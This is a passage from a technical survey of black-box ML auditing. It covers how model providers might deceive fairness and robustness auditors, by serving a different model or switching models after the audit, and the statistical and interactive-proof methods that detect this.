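A provider can also deceive an auditor deliberately. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a platform that shows one model to its users and another to the auditor. They write that auditors currently have to notify platforms in advance, which gives platforms time to prepare. They cite two cases involving Meta, though neither proves that the company intended to deceive. In one, researchers found inconsistencies in data the company had shared with them. In the other, critics found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm had behaved differently before and during a study of its effects.

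An auditor can directly compare the decisions it gets with the decisions customers get. Suppose it collects the decisions made on 299 randomly chosen real applicants, then submits the same applications itself. If all 299 decisions match, the auditor can be 95% confident that the model it queried and the model used on customers differ on fewer than 1% of applicants.

Local robustness is especially easy to fake. The provider could store every input the auditor sends and give the same label to any later input within the claimed radius. Both inputs in each pair would then get the same label, whatever the model does for customers. To prevent this, the auditor can send the two inputs from different accounts, at different times and mixed with ordinary inputs. This works for a fixed plan, such as estimating noise sensitivity, because the auditor can draw all the inputs in advance and shuffle them.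 The auditor can't shuffle the queries in an adaptive search, because each one depends on the answer to the last.

### Switching models after the audit

In other cases, the provider answers honestly during the audit and replaces the model afterwards. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) examine how much such a provider can change its model without being detected. The provider first tells the auditor what class of models it uses, such as decision trees up to a certain depth. After the audit, it may switch to any model in that class that gives the same answers to all the recorded queries, so repeating them won't reveal the switch.

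The property in their proofs is demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of two groups. The auditor wants queries that leave the provider little room, meaning that all the models consistent with the answers have similar differences in approval rates. If the class contains every possible way of labelling the inputs, the largest possible disagreement between two consistent models is

2 − (s₁ + s₀)

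where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group's possible inputs that the auditor has queried. Before the first query, it is 2, because the difference can be anything from −1 to 1. After querying 10% of each group's inputs, it is still 1.8. For the loan model, a million queries divided evenly would leave 1.998.

The formula depends on how many inputs the auditor queries from each group, but not on which ones. So no strategy, adaptive or not, can beat random sampling that takes as many inputs from each group as the strategy does. Random sampling still isn't a good defence, because it leaves the same 1.8.

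The theorem requires a model class that can fit any labels on all inputs. Godinot and colleagues try to extend it to models that can fit any labels on a limited set of inputs and still predict well elsewhere. They conclude that no method can audit the large models now in production more efficiently than random sampling. But their bound for this case is zero or negative when the auditor queries the same share of each group, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

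Their experiments provide some evidence for a weaker conclusion. They tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 people, using 500 combinations of settings. They measured each model class's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and its manipulability by how much room a provider had left after an audit of 10% of the data.

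Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets and came close to its maximum of 2 on two of them. It stayed lower on COMPAS, the dataset about criminal defendants, where no class could fit random labels well. On the two larger datasets, the most accurate models had low capacity and left almost no room for manipulation, so honest providers would often choose models that are easy to audit. But within each type of model, a dishonest provider could move from the most accurate class to the most manipulable one and usually lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions were trees and linear models on the smallest dataset.

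These results concern fairness, and Godinot and colleagues describe the problem as open for measures that don't compare rates in this way. It is therefore unknown whether random sampling is also the best strategy for robustness, but robustness audits have the same weakness. Suppose the loan model passes an audit of 299 pairs. The lender then switches to a model that gives the 598 recorded answers on the audited inputs and approves any other applicant only if she gave an odd number of "yes" answers. Repeating the audit's queries would not reveal any change, even though the noise sensitivity is now above 99.999%. A single new pair would almost certainly expose the switch, so a follow-up audit should use new inputs.

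### What the auditor already knows

An auditor who knows the right answers to some of the queries may notice when a platform gives implausible answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues turn this into a test. The auditor collects a labelled dataset, sends its inputs to the platform, and checks that the answers satisfy demographic parity and that their error against the labels is below a threshold τ. A platform that makes an unfair model look fair has to change some of the model's answers, which may push the error over the threshold.

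The auditor has to keep the labels private, because a public benchmark doesn't protect against misleading answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that if a platform knows which models the auditor would find plausible, it can always pick one that is also fair, and so pass both checks.

If the labels are private, the platform's best option is to change as few of its real answers as possible. The chance of catching the platform depends on the number of queries and on the ratio δ/τ, where δ is the distance from the auditor's own labels to the nearest set of fair answers. If the correct labels are very unequal between the groups, fair answers look suspicious. The chance of detection is zero when δ is zero and 100% when δ equals τ.

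This calculation assumes that the platform's real answers are equally likely to lie anywhere within distance τ of the auditor's labels. When there are many queries, almost all of that space is near its edge. With 100 queries, only about 0.003% of it lies within 0.9τ of the labels. The calculation therefore effectively assumes that the honest model only just meets the accuracy threshold. A more accurate model would leave the platform more room to change answers without being caught, so the real detection rate may be lower.

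The proof is again about demographic parity, and the method seems to transfer badly to local robustness. Faking parity lowers accuracy when the true labels violate it, but faking robustness usually doesn't, because a change too small to see rarely alters what an image shows. The correct labels already satisfy the robustness claim, which corresponds to δ = 0, the case in which the method never detects anything. A provider that stored its label for each image and reused it for near-copies would look both robust and accurate. An auditor with private labels would still catch a cruder trick, such as giving every image the same label.

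### Legitimate updates

Providers also have honest reasons to change a model. A lender may get more data or enter a market where its old model works badly. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that a comprehensive audit can take months. They argue that requiring a provider to keep all its audit answers unchanged is too strict, because enough fixed answers can determine a simple model almost completely. But Godinot and colleagues found that fixed answers barely restrict a provider whose model class can fit any data.

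Ajarra and Basu propose that the provider tell the auditor which class of models it may switch to. The auditor estimates the audited property from random inputs labelled by the current model, then looks for models in that class with the same value. "Weak" auditing requires finding one such model, and "strong" auditing requires finding them all. The provider could then switch to any model the auditor finds without changing the audited property. Both kinds of auditing are possible whenever the class is finite. For infinite classes, the number of samples needed for weak auditing depends on a new measure of complexity they call the SP dimension.

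The guarantees are for statistical parity, also called demographic parity. Ajarra and Basu also define robust risk within their framework and describe the extension as natural, but the data requirement for robust risk is harder to meet. One label per applicant is enough to estimate approval rates, while robust risk requires checking each applicant's whole neighbourhood.

A simpler check is to measure how many labels an update changed. Suppose all profiles are equally likely and the update changes the labels of a share d of them. A pair can start or stop disagreeing only if at least one of its two labels changed, so the noise sensitivity moves by at most 2d. Each changed label can affect the robustness of 31 profiles, including its own, so the robust risk at radius 1 moves by at most 31d. If d is 0.1%, these limits are 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points. If about 3,000 new random inputs all get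 the same label from both versions, this shows that d is below 0.1%. The provider has to keep the old version available for this test.

### Letting the model owner do most of the work

A model's owner often has more computing power and staff than the auditor. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, September 2026) shows how an auditor can use the owner's work without trusting it. Its protocols check claims about what share of records has a certain property, provided the auditor can determine whether any given record has it.

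Suppose the owner of the image classifier claims that heavy random noise changes the label of 20% of images. Each record is then an image and a noisy copy of it, and the property is that their labels differ. The auditor must accept the claim if it is within ε_c of the true share and reject it if it is off by more than ε_f. If the error falls between these thresholds, the auditor may do either. The gap g = ε_f − ε_c determines how much work the audit takes.

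The simplest version works like this:

1. The auditor draws a number of records proportional to 1/g² and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them and reports the result for each.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of the reported results is too far from it.
4. The auditor picks a number of records proportional to 1/g at random, runs the model on them, and rejects the claim if any result differs from the owner's report.

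If the claim is off by more than ε_f, the owner can pass step 3 only by misreporting many records. If g = 0.01 and each part of the argument is allowed a 5% chance of error, the owner evaluates about 295,000 records and would have to lie about more than 0.5% of them. The auditor can check 598 of those records and have a 95% chance of catching at least one lie. Working alone, the auditor would have to evaluate about 74,000 records, according to Hoeffding's inequality.

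Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs at least on the order of 1/g evaluations, and that the two parties together need on the order of 1/g². They also reduce the amount of data the parties exchange. In one version, the owner reports only a total for the whole sample, then splits it into totals for two halves. The auditor picks one half at random, and the two parties repeat the process on that half until a single record is left to check.

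The saving is largest for shares well away from 0% and 100%. An auditor who only wants to show that noise sensitivity is below 1% can do so with 299 pairs, fewer than the 598 checks here, if the answers match in every pair.

The auditor's work also depends on where the records come from. If they come from a real population, the auditor still has to collect on the order of 1/g² of them, even though the owner evaluates most. With a public generator, both parties can recreate the records from a short random seed, and the auditor has to generate only about 1/g. The seed could come from a lottery drawn after the owner has fixed the model, and many auditors could then reuse the owner's evaluations. But the result applies only to the generated records. If the generator's distribution differs from the real one by up to 3% in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event),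 the true share can differ by another 3 percentage points.

Noise sensitivity fits this form exactly. Couteau and colleagues list it among their applications as average-case robustness, but add that it doesn't certify robustness to every permitted change. Robust risk fits only if the auditor can check a whole neighbourhood, which is feasible for the loan model (18,538 queries for 598 applicants at radius 1) but not for images. The approach doesn't help with the lender's original claim, which allows no exceptions, because g would have to be so small that 1/g checks would cover nearly every pair.

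For text, the owner and the auditor may disagree about a record, for example about whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. A variant of the protocol tolerates this if g is more than twice their average disagreement.

The protocols don't prevent the manipulations described above. They catch an owner who misreports the results of a fixed model, but their guarantee doesn't cover an owner who can change the model after seeing the audit records. Couteau and colleagues call linking their protocols to work on such changes one of the most important directions for research. Cryptographic proofs are one possible link, because they could limit the owner's freedom to cheat. Godinot and colleagues recommend either exploring audits based on certificates that the provider must produce or giving regulators more than black-box access.
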